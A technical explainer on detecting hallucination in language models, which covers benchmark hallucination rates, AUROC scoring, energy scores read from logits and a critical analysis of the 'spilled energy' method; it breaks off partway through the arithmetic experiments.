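# Detecting hallucination in language models from reconstruction and energy signals

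## Hallucination, model signals and how a detector is scored

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Hallucination usually means model output that is false or contradicts the source the model was working from. These errors are hard to spot because they tend to read as smoothly as correct answers. The obvious way to catch one is to look the claim up, but some detection methods use a number taken from the model instead. The number may be an "energy" computed from the raw scores behind each word, or a measure of how much repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. It may also be the error in reconstructing the question from the answer, or in reconstructing one of the model's internal states.

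Nobody would need such detectors if models declined to answer whenever they lacked the facts. Many of the leading ones don't. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described a test of this behaviour that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis still runs. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions with short, exact answers, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no documents and no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The firm's "hallucination rate" is then

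$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right. It does not mean that half of all its answers were wrong.

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the hallucination rate at 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, against 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. A model can answer more questions correctly and still hallucinate often. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right, 79%, and has a net score (right minus wrong) of 67. That implies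 about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, more than half of the 21 it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58% right but gives fewer than 5 wrong answers per hundred.

A year earlier the rates were 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, but they cannot be compared directly with the newer rates because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since changed the question set. The questions are also hard by design, so the rates are a poor guide to how often everyday replies are wrong. They do show that models still make many confident errors for a detector to find, despite an instruction to abstain.

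### Three targets under one name

Studies of "hallucination detection" differ in what they try to detect. *HAD* (2025), which introduces a set of detection models, defines hallucination to include both factual errors and content unfaithful to the supplied context. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats these as two separate types. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), a thesis, makes the same distinction but covers only the factual type. Confabulation, a further category, overlaps with both types.

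A *factual error* is a statement that conflicts with facts about the world. One question in the AA-Omniscience paper is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, and the paper gives 28.0 as an example of a wrong answer. If a model answers 28.0 every time, a detector that looks for disagreement among repeated answers will miss the error. A detector that reads the model's internal state might catch it, if that state differs between recalled facts and invented ones.

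*Unfaithfulness* is conflict with a supplied document or prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary says the regulator rejected it. This summary is both unfaithful and false, but a summary can be one without the other. If the article had wrongly reported a rejection, a summary repeating the error would be faithful but false, and a summary that silently corrected it would be true but unfaithful. A signal that compares the summary with the article is suited to detecting unfaithfulness. A signal that reflects what the model absorbed in training may be misleading, because it could rate the corrected summary above the faithful one.

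For methods based on repeated answers, *confabulation* means a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily when the model is asked the same question again, for example from 28.0 to 22.5 to 26.1. These methods detect the error from the disagreement between answers. A detector that sees only one answer has much less evidence, because 22.5 doesn't look unusual on its own.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" differently, for an error that no rephrasing, change of instruction or change of sampling settings will correct. It uses "semantic illusion" for an error that some such change does correct. Its definition of confabulation includes the stable 28.0, which the other usage excludes. The two senses overlap only when the answers vary and are all wrong.

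Kim and colleagues also want to exclude "I don't know" from hallucination, which the field generally does not do. They audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty differ, but only 4 said their own work had separated them.

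The mix-up affects results. Kim and colleagues ran seven uncertainty-based detectors on trivia questions answered by two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The detectors gave their highest average score, 0.61, to replies that admitted uncertainty. Persistent errors averaged 0.54 and correctable ones 0.43. A detector can therefore score well partly by flagging replies that already admit uncertainty. When the researchers added a prompt that allowed the models to say "I don't know", persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of all incorrect responses, and the detectors missed about half of those that remained. Results varied widely between detectors, and two small models are limited evidence. But as expected, signals read from internal states caught persistent errors better than correctable ones, while signals based on the model's stated confidence did worst on persistent errors.

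### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds a long vector of numbers for that token, the *hidden state*. From the final hidden state at the last position the model computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

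$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

In a simplified example, a model continuing "The leader of the first expedition to reach the South Pole was" has only three tokens to choose from, with logits of 3 for Amundsen, 2 for Scott and 0 for Shackleton. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 28.5, so the probabilities are roughly 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits and not on their overall level. Energy-based detectors use that overall level in the hope that it carries information too.

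The model then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here Amundsen. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so this model would name Scott about one time in four. Before the softmax, the model divides the logits by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of Scott drops to about 12%, and at higher temperatures it grows. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

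This is why one question can get several answers. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a chatbot that is asked the same simple arithmetic question a hundred times under identical conditions and answers correctly most of the time. The article reports on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures how many easy questions a model answers correctly on every attempt. The best model scores 92.4%.

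The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

$$P(A \mid Q) = \prod_{j} P(q_j \mid q_{<j})$$

where $Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer, $q_j$ one of the answer's tokens and $q_{<j}$ all the text that precedes it. Length alone drags this number down. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, though the model was never in much doubt, and for that reason many detectors average over tokens instead of multiplying.

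### What a detector can read

A detector can be used only where the model signals it needs are available. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol, sorts methods into three levels of access. Black-box methods use only the output text, for example by comparing several sampled answers or asking the model how confident it is. Gray-box methods also use token probabilities. White-box methods need the model's internals, such as hidden states or attention maps (records of how strongly each token draws on the others).

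Companies that offer a closed model through an interface generally don't let users inspect its internal signals. Outsiders can still use text-only methods and, if the interface returns probabilities, some gray-box methods. They can't access hidden states, and in most cases they can't compute the energy score either, because it depends on the overall level of the raw logits. The softmax removes that level, so it can't be recovered from the probabilities.

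Researchers outside the large companies can run energy and hidden-state detectors only on models whose weights they can download, so nearly all the evidence about these signals comes from such models. Li and colleagues used models from the Llama and Qwen families, most of them much smaller than the largest systems. The guessing rates of 50% and more come from closed models, on which only the companies themselves could run these detectors. Li and colleagues also found that more access to a model raised the best achievable performance but did not give dependable gains.

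### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

In this field, a detector gives each answer a single numerical score and flags the answer if the score is above a threshold. A higher score means the answer is more suspect.

Say a detector has scored four answers. Two are false, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two are correct, with scores of 0.6 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches one false answer, misses the other and raises one false alarm. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both false answers and still raises one false alarm. Raising it to 0.7 removes the false alarm but catches only one false answer. Which threshold is best depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, which varies by use.

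To compare detectors without settling that, researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. The four answers make four such pairs.

| False answer | Correct answer | Right order? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
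| 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. A value well below 0.5 means the score is informative but ranks examples in reverse, which flipping its sign would correct.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score doesn't change it, so it can compare a method that produces energies with one that produces entropies. It also doesn't account for how common errors are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when false answers are rare. Its reliability depends on the accuracy of the labels marking which answers were false. Li and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, label the answers, and they left abstentions out of the scoring.

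### From a model's signal to the truth

A probability measures how strongly the model favours a token given the text before it, disagreement measures how much its answers vary, and a reconstruction error measures how well one thing can be rebuilt from another. None of the numbers described so far is computed by checking an answer against the facts about coal coke or the South Pole. As Li and colleagues note, these models learn by next-token prediction, which rewards likely text and does not directly reward true answers. Any link between such a signal and whether an answer is true therefore needs explaining.

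There are several plausible reasons why a model's signals might help detect hallucination. Much of the training text may be accurate on the topics people ask about, so likely statements would often be true. There are usually many ways to get a fact wrong and few ways to get it right, so a model's answers should vary when it doesn't know the fact and repeat when it does. Recalling a fact and making one up may also be different processes inside the network, which leave different traces in its hidden states.

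Each of these is a hypothesis about models and their training data, and each can hold for one set of questions and fail for another. A popular misconception is hard to detect because it appears often in the training text. The model may well give it high probability and repeat it in every sample, and the internal traces may look like those of ordinary recall.

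## The energy score read from a model's logits

The energy score is a single number that captures the overall level of a model's logits, which the softmax discards. Its name and formula come from physics, and researchers first used it to detect unfamiliar images.

### Energy-based models

An *energy-based model* gives every possible configuration $x$, such as an image or a piece of text, a number called its energy, $E(x)$. It converts energies into probabilities like this:

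$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} e^{-E(x')}$$

The partition function $Z$ adds up the same exponential over every possible configuration, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Because of the minus sign, low energy means high probability. With only two configurations, of energies 1 and 3, the exponentials would be about 0.37 and 0.05, and the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. Each extra unit of energy divides the probability by about 2.7. In physics, the same formula describes a system at a fixed temperature, which is more likely to be in any given low-energy state than in any given high-energy one.

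Any function that returns a number can serve as the energy. The normalizing constant $Z$ can't be computed in practice, because that would require summing over every possible image. But $Z$ is the same for all images, so the image with lower energy is more probable, even when neither probability is known.

### Rereading a classifier

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that an ordinary classifier can be read this way. A classifier takes an input $x$ and computes a logit $f_y(x)$ for each label $y$. They treated that logit as minus the energy of the input and label together:

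$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

Adding this up over all the labels gives the probability of the input alone:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

Comparing this with the definition of an energy-based model shows what the energy of the input must be:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$$

Dividing $p(x, y)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives back the ordinary softmax, so the classifier's predictions don't change. The new step is to treat the softmax's denominator as a measure of how probable the input is.

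Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used a version with a temperature $T$:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)/T}$$

They found that temperatures above 1 made familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart, so they recommended $T = 1$, which also simplifies the formula.

In a language model, the labels are the tokens in the vocabulary and the input is all the text so far. The South Pole example had logits of 3, 2 and 0, whose exponentials summed to 28.5. The natural logarithm of 28.5 is 3.35, so the energy at that step is −3.35.

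| Logits | Probabilities | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 | 0.997, 0.002, 0.001 | −8.003 |
| 3, −3, −4 | 0.997, 0.002, 0.001 | −3.003 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −9.099 |

The top two rows have identical probabilities because their logits differ only by a constant 5, but their energies also differ by 5, so the energy contains information that the probabilities don't. The bottom row has the lowest energy even though no single answer is most probable, so low energy doesn't necessarily mean that the model is confident in one answer.

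### Spotting unfamiliar images

Liu and colleagues wanted to detect inputs unlike anything in a classifier's training data. The usual method flagged an image if the classifier's top probability was low, but classifiers often give unfamiliar images very high probabilities. In one of their examples, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave its top label a probability of 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. The energies of the two images were further apart, at −11.19 for the familiar image and −7.11 for the house number.

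"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" explains the difference between the energy score and the top probability by showing that the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the top logit. Familiar images tend to have lower energies but higher top logits, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

They then tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on six sets of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the top-probability method also accepted an average of 51% of the unfamiliar ones, while the energy score accepted 33%. AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks familiar images above unfamiliar ones across all thresholds, improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and the top-probability method had the higher AUROC on two of the six sets.

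### The level that training leaves free

The overall level of the logits is hard to interpret. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on the probability a classifier or language model gives the right label or token, so adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change it. The constant could be different for every input, so two networks could make identical predictions and still rank the same inputs in opposite orders by energy.

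Grathwohl and colleagues used this freedom. They trained their network to give real images a high $p(x)$ as well as the right labels, so training also set the level. Each training step required generating artificial images from the model, which took a lot of computation, and training regularly diverged and had to be restarted.

Liu and colleagues needed no such step for their basic detector. They argued that ordinary training already lowers the energy of familiar inputs, because it raises the logit of the right label and the log-sum-exp mostly follows the largest logit. This is plausible, but it assumes that the average logit stays roughly constant, which the training objective does not enforce. Training also pushes the other logits down, and their combined downward push exactly equals the upward push on the right one. For example, if three logits start at 0, the energy is −1.10. If training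 raises the right one to 2 and lowers the others to −1, the average stays at 0 and the energy falls to −2.09.

Other features of a network may limit the constant shared by all its logits. The last layer computes each logit from the hidden state and a set of weights for that token. These weights usually start small and random, so the average logit starts near zero, and plain gradient descent on a separate output layer leaves the average of the weights across tokens unchanged. Weight decay, a common regularisation method that shrinks all weights, also works against a large shared constant because it doesn't improve predictions.

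But if these forces held the average logit at exactly zero, the energy would contain no information beyond the probabilities. The probabilities would determine every logit, and the energy would equal the average log-probability across the whole vocabulary. This average could still be a useful summary, but a strange one, because it would depend mostly on the thousands of tokens to which the model gave almost no probability.

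Training can also set the level directly. Some language model developers keep training stable by adding a small penalty on the square of the log-sum-exp, often written $\log Z$. (This $Z$ is a sum over tokens, not over all possible texts.) The penalty stops the level from being arbitrary, but it pulls the energy towards zero on all training text and might flatten the differences that a detector needs. Liu and colleagues instead used a penalty to create differences, fine-tuning their classifier to give familiar images low energy and a large collection of other images high energy. The share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones fell from 33% to 3%. So the level can be very informative if the model is trained for this with examples of what to reject.

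There is also evidence that ordinary training produces a useful energy score, at least for images. An ordinary classifier's energy distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.67 for the $p(x)$ that Grathwohl and colleagues had explicitly trained.

For language models the evidence is mixed. For each of 1,323 scientific papers, Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, gave seven open models the real hypothesis and fifteen wrong ones. They ranked the hypotheses first by the average negative log-probability of the tokens, then by the average of minus the raw logit of each token, which equals the negative log-probability plus the energy score. Comparing the two rankings shows whether the level of the logits adds anything to the log-probability.

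Including the level of the logits raised the share of papers for which the real hypothesis ranked first in three of the seven models: from 32% to 53% for Llama 3.2 1B, from 37% to 46% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 33% to 41% for Mistral 7B. It lowered the share for the other four, most sharply for Gemma 2 2B, from 35% to 13.5%. Averaged over all seven models, scoring with and without the level gave almost equal results. Rajwal and colleagues conjecture that Gemma 2 did badly because its design compresses large logits towards a ceiling.

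These results suggest that the level carries information in some language models, though its usefulness depends on the model. They are weaker evidence that the level reflects truth. The researchers acknowledge that the real hypotheses, which experts wrote, may simply read better than the wrong ones.

### From unfamiliar to false

Even a perfect measure of how familiar an input is would not measure whether the model's output is true, and Liu and colleagues never claimed that theirs did. For their classifier, familiarity and correctness were closely related. A network trained to label only animals and vehicles will mislabel a picture of a house number, because none of its labels is right.

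Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, extend this reasoning to language models. They regard the classifier's forced choice as a kind of hallucination and argue that detecting out-of-distribution inputs and detecting hallucinations both require measuring a model's uncertainty. One obstacle they list is that many image detectors need statistics from the training data, which are rarely available for a language model. Another is that the vocabulary has hundreds of thousands of tokens, while a typical classifier has at most thousands of labels. The third is that a language model often samples its tokens at random.

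Their own detectors don't use the energy score. One measures how closely the final hidden state aligns with the weights of the top token, and the other measures how far the hidden state would have to move for a different token to rank first. On commonsense questions answered by Llama 3.2 3B, the better of the two reached an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.63 for perplexity, a standard measure of how low a probability the model assigns to its own text. This result gives some support for borrowing ideas from image recognition, but it doesn't show that the energy score itself transfers to language models.

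A language model also differs from a classifier in that it can write the correct answer to almost any question, because its vocabulary contains the necessary tokens. Unfamiliar input makes an error more likely but doesn't guarantee one. A model may correctly recall the heating value of coal coke from a single table in its training data, and it may repeat a popular misconception in very familiar words. If energy tracked familiarity, a detector based on it would wrongly flag the coal coke answer and miss the misconception.

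Another problem is that the energy at a given step is computed from all the logits and does not depend on which token the model then picks. In the South Pole example, the energy is −3.35 whether the model writes Amundsen or Scott next. The choice can affect only the energies of later steps, once the name is part of the text. An energy computed from the question alone can at best identify questions that the model is likely to get wrong. Two later methods use the chosen tokens. Spilled energy compares the chosen token's logit with the log-sum-exp at the next step, and semantic energy averages the logits of answers that share a meaning.

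### How well the plain score detects errors

Researchers now mostly use the plain energy score as a baseline for newer methods. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) compares it with the paper's own detector, HIDE, which measures how strongly the answer's hidden states depend on the question's. The comparison covers six open models and four sets of questions. RACE and SQuAD questions come with a passage that contains or supports the answer, so they test faithfulness. Natural Questions and TriviaQA questions were asked without a passage, so they test factual knowledge. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. The table gives the energy score's AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

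| Model | RACE | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

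The four Llama models average below 0.5 and the two Gemma models average above it. Chatterjee and colleagues don't say whether they treated high or low energy as suspect, but neither choice would work for all six models. Flipping the sign would raise the Llama averages to around 0.6 and push the Gemma averages below 0.5. Their other measure, the correlation between the score and correctness, is also negative on average for every Llama model and positive for both Gemma models. Someone using the energy score would therefore need labelled examples from each new model to learn whether high or low energy indicates hallucination. HIDE averaged between 0.70 and 0.74 on all six models, with no change of sign.

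The 0.93 for Gemma 2 9B Instruct on TriviaQA is the highest figure that any method reached in this comparison, but it should be read with caution because perplexity scored 0.29 on the same answers, far below chance. Something other than correctness, such as the format of this model's answers, may have influenced both scores. The Gemma 2 family also stands out in the hypothesis experiment, though in the opposite direction. The squeezed logits could be involved in both cases, but neither study tested that.

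Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested the score on prewritten statements instead of models' own answers. They used 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. They tested 12 open base models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. The energy score had an average AUROC of 0.552, the lowest of the ten methods they compared, though only slightly below several others. Perplexity reached 0.644. The energy score did little better in English (0.555) than in Thai (0.530), so poor knowledge of some languages doesn't fully explain the weak result. Averaging over many models could also obscure reversals like those Chatterjee and colleagues found.

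The energy score looks much better in the same study on expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a method's stated confidence and how often it is right. Its error was 0.151, the fourth lowest of the ten methods, while perplexity had the highest at 0.477. But energies are not probabilities, so Srey and colleagues had to rescale them to run from 0 to 1 before computing this figure. A method can also have a low calibration error without separating true statements from false ones, for example by giving every statement a confidence of 50% when half of them are true. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and truth, helps to detect this problem. The energy score got 0.273, which is worse than the 0.25 a method would get by giving every statement a confidence of 50%.

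## Spilled energy: the mismatch between consecutive tokens

In *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026) proposed a score that depends on which token the model chooses, unlike the plain energy score. They argue that the chosen token's logit should equal the log-sum-exp one step later. They call the difference between the two spilled energy and report that it tends to be larger when the answer is wrong.

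The method needs only the raw logits from a single answer, without labelled training data or repeated sampling. Minut and colleagues count any error as a hallucination, including biased output and failures of common sense, so some of their tests have little to do with invented facts.

### Two energies for the same text

Let $z_i(k)$ be the logit of token $k$ at step $i$, and let $x_i$ be the token the model chooses at that step. The log-sum-exp of the logits, $L_i = \log \sum_k e^{z_i(k)}$, is the negative of the energy score.

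The softmax makes the log-probability of the chosen token a difference between two of these numbers:

$$\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = z_i(x_i) - L_i$$

The definition of conditional probability also makes it a difference, this time between the log-probabilities of two texts, one that includes the new token and one that stops just before it:

$$\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \log p(x_{\le i}) - \log p(x_{<i})$$

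Minut and colleagues match the two lines term by term, much as Grathwohl and colleagues did for image classifiers. The chosen logit then corresponds to the text including the new token, and the log-sum-exp corresponds to the text before it. The negative of each is an energy.

Suppose the model has just written "Amundsen" and is about to choose the next word. The text before this new choice now includes "Amundsen", so the new log-sum-exp stands for exactly the text that the logit of "Amundsen" stood for one step earlier. The same text has two energies, $-z_i(x_i)$ from one step and $-L_{i+1}$ from the next. Spilled energy is the gap between them:

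$$\Delta_i = L_{i+1} - z_i(x_i)$$

Amundsen had a logit of 3 in the earlier example. If the log-sum-exp at the next step were 4.2, the gap would be 1.2. If the model had instead written Scott, with a logit of 2, and the next log-sum-exp were still 4.2, the gap would be 2.2.

The paper is inconsistent about the sign of spilled energy. The formula above follows from its definitions of the two energies, but the last line of its definition of spilled energy gives the negative of that formula, the chosen logit minus the log-sum-exp. We use the formula above because it fits the paper's statement that wrong answers get higher values, so from here on a larger $\Delta$ means a more suspect token.

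### Whether the gap should be zero

Minut and colleagues write that the gap "should always be zero" in a model that handles these energies correctly. Two appendices give the argument.

One of them concerns a single step. The sum of the exponentials of the logits, over every possible text and next token, equals the sum of the exponentials of the log-sum-exps over every possible text. Both energies therefore have the same normalising constant, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This is correct, and it justifies treating a single softmax as a ratio of two energy-based models. But the total covers texts of only one length. The next step has its own total, for texts one token longer, and the argument doesn't show that the two totals are equal.

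The other appendix explains the link between steps using a sequence of three tokens. The energy of the first two tokens enters the calculation twice, first as a logit and then as a log-sum-exp. The probability of those two tokens also appears twice in the chain rule, where it cancels. If the energies are to play the same role as the probabilities, they should cancel too, and any remainder looks like an error in the model.

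The chain rule requires the probability of a text to be the same wherever it appears, but it doesn't require this of logits. A logit matches the log-probability of the text only up to a constant, and this constant can differ at every step because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax. It is therefore always possible to remove the gaps without changing any prediction.

If the token chosen at the first step has a logit of 6.0 and the log-sum-exp at the second step is 7.5, the gap is 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 from every logit at the second step closes the gap by lowering the log-sum-exp to 6.0, and it doesn't change that step's probabilities. But it also lowers the logit of the token chosen at the second step by 1.5, which widens the next gap from 1.0 to 2.5. Closing that gap requires subtracting 2.5 from every logit at the third step. The table continues the calculation.

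| Step | Probability of chosen token | Chosen logit | Log-sum-exp | Shift | New chosen logit | New log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 7.0 | 7.5 | −1.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 7.8 | 8.0 | −2.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

After the shifts, each log-sum-exp equals the chosen logit in the row above. In general, let $c_1 = 0$ and $c_{i+1} = c_i + \Delta_i$, and subtract $c_i$ from every logit at step $i$. The new gap is

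$$(L_{i+1} - c_{i+1}) - (z_i(x_i) - c_i) = \Delta_i - \Delta_i = 0$$

The shift at each step depends only on the text already written, and every text has only one history, so the same rule works for all possible texts. The resulting model gives every sentence exactly the same probability as before and has no spilled energy at any step. Different shifts could produce any other pattern of gaps, including one in which true answers have larger gaps than false ones. Spilled energy therefore depends on the level at which the network sets its logits as well as on what the model predicts.

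We should expect gaps even in a good language model. Without them, the model's log-sum-exp would fall at every token by the negative log-probability of that token and never rise. After 500 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, it would have dropped by about 347. Most current language models could not sustain this fall, because they normalise the final hidden state, which keeps the logits within bounds however long the text is.

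Other researchers have worked with the same quantity without treating it as a fault. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) proved that every model that writes one token at a time corresponds exactly to an energy-based model that scores whole responses. Their formula for converting one into the other uses the negative of this gap as the reward for each token. The correspondence holds for any rewards, so the gap does not have to be zero.

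Minut and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that neither the architecture nor the training loss forces the two energies to match. Their conference slides attribute the mismatch to this missing constraint. That explanation is right, but it undercuts the idea that a gap means the model has made an error. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better If You Treat It as an Energy-Based One* (2022) added an energy-based objective to the training of a model that generates step by step.

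### Surprise plus a change of level

None of this rules out that the gap detects errors in practice. To see why it might, add $L_i$ to the formula and subtract it again:

$$\Delta_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + (L_{i+1} - L_i)$$

The first term on the right-hand side is the token's negative log-probability, or surprisal, the standard measure of how unlikely the token was under the model. The bracketed term is the change in the log-sum-exp from one step to the next. In the top row of the table, the gap of 1.5 is the sum of a surprisal of 0.4 and a rise of 1.1 in the log-sum-exp.

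In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive the same split, again with the sign reversed, and use the result as a reward for judging a model's responses. They also show that the changes in level cancel when the rewards are added up over a whole response, which leaves its log-probability plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Similarly, the gaps over a short answer inside a longer reply add up to the answer's total surprisal plus the difference between the levels just after and just before it.

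Spilled energy is therefore surprisal, a standard confidence measure, plus the change in level. Adding the same constant to every logit at one step leaves the surprisal and the predictions the same, so the change in level can take any value without affecting either. If wrong answers tend to contain improbable tokens, spilled energy will be higher for them even if the change in level is pure noise.

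The change in level may still be informative, because a network uses the same weights for every text and the levels it arrives at are not random. The log-sum-exp might move in a characteristic way after a wrong name, and an experiment could show this without relying on the chain rule. But a correlation between spilled energy and error would not be enough. The experiment would have to show that spilled energy detects errors better than surprisal alone, computed on the same tokens and combined in the same way. Minut and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their "logit" baseline is the raw logit of the chosen token, which still contains the arbitrary level of its own step.

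The comparison would also matter to people who use a closed model through an API, because they can sometimes get the surprisal but not the change in level.

Minut and colleagues show that the gap also changes when the logits are divided by a temperature. At very high temperatures, the size of the gap approaches the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.8 for 128,000 tokens. Scores computed at different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

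### From gaps to a score for the answer

A model asked for the capital of Italy may reply "The capital of Italy is Rome." Only "Rome" answers the question, so the detector uses only the gaps there. Minut and colleagues took this idea from Hadas Orgad and colleagues' *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), which used it with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states.

These *exact-answer tokens* are easy to find when the task has a fixed list of answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, because a program can search the reply for the label. For open questions, a helper model, Mistral 7B Instruct, reads the question and the reply and copies out the short answer, or reports that there isn't one. The program checks that the copied words occur in the reply. If five attempts fail, it drops the reply from the analysis. The helper doesn't have access to the correct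 answer, so it can't pass that information to the detector.

Minut and colleagues report extraction success rates for six tasks with Mistral Instruct, from 87% on HotpotQA to 94% on questions about films. Between 6% and 13% of replies, depending on the task, therefore got no score. A detector in everyday use would need a rule for these replies. They are unlikely to be a random sample, because extraction can fail when a reply avoids the question.

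An answer of several tokens has several gaps, which the detector has to reduce to one number. Minut and colleagues found that taking the minimum worked best. Which token this selects depends on the sign convention for the gaps. Suppose a name has two tokens with gaps of 4.0 and 0.2. The minimum is 0.2, which belongs to the token with less evidence of hallucination. With the sign reversed, the values are −4.0 and −0.2, and the minimum is −4.0, which belongs to the token with the larger mismatch.

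The paper does not make clear which of these its benchmark scores use. But its plot of the benchmark values runs from about −50 to 0, while the plots for a separate arithmetic test run from roughly −1 to 7 or less. This suggests that the benchmark experiments used the reversed sign and therefore scored each answer by its worst token. That would be the more sensible rule, since a single wrong token can make a whole name or number wrong.

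Independent evidence supports judging an answer by its worst token. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) compared several detectors that need only one response. Scoring an answer by its least probable token usually beat perplexity, which averages over all the tokens, by around ten points of AUROC on a 100-point scale. It also clearly beat the energy score.

Minut and colleagues averaged results over nine benchmarks and four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Restricting the score to the exact answer raised the AUROC of spilled energy by 24 points, to 0.73. That implies about 0.49 for the whole reply, which is no better than guessing. The paper writes the gain as a percentage, however, and if it means a relative gain, the starting point was 0.59. Raw logits gained only 9 points. The energy score, which the paper calls marginal energy, gained 20 points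 when pooled by the minimum and 4 when pooled by the maximum.

The reason seems to be false alarms elsewhere in the sentence, mostly at punctuation marks and at the first word. Many continuations are acceptable there, so the model spreads its probability over them and the gap is large even when nothing is wrong. For example, a sentence could begin with "The", "Rome" or "Italy's", and an unexpected choice among these is not evidence of a factual error. Much of the detector's success therefore depends on a helper that selects which tokens to check.

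### Errors planted in long sums

Minut and colleagues first tested the measure on additions of 13-digit integers. For each sum, they prepared a correct solution and an incorrect one, adding a random offset to the right answer to make the latter. The offset was 1,000 to 10,000 in the easy version, 100 to 1,000 in the medium one, and 1 to 10 in the hard one. The test was *teacher-forced*, meaning that the models processed prewritten answers instead of generating their own. The models were Llama 3 8B, its instruction-tuned version, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct.

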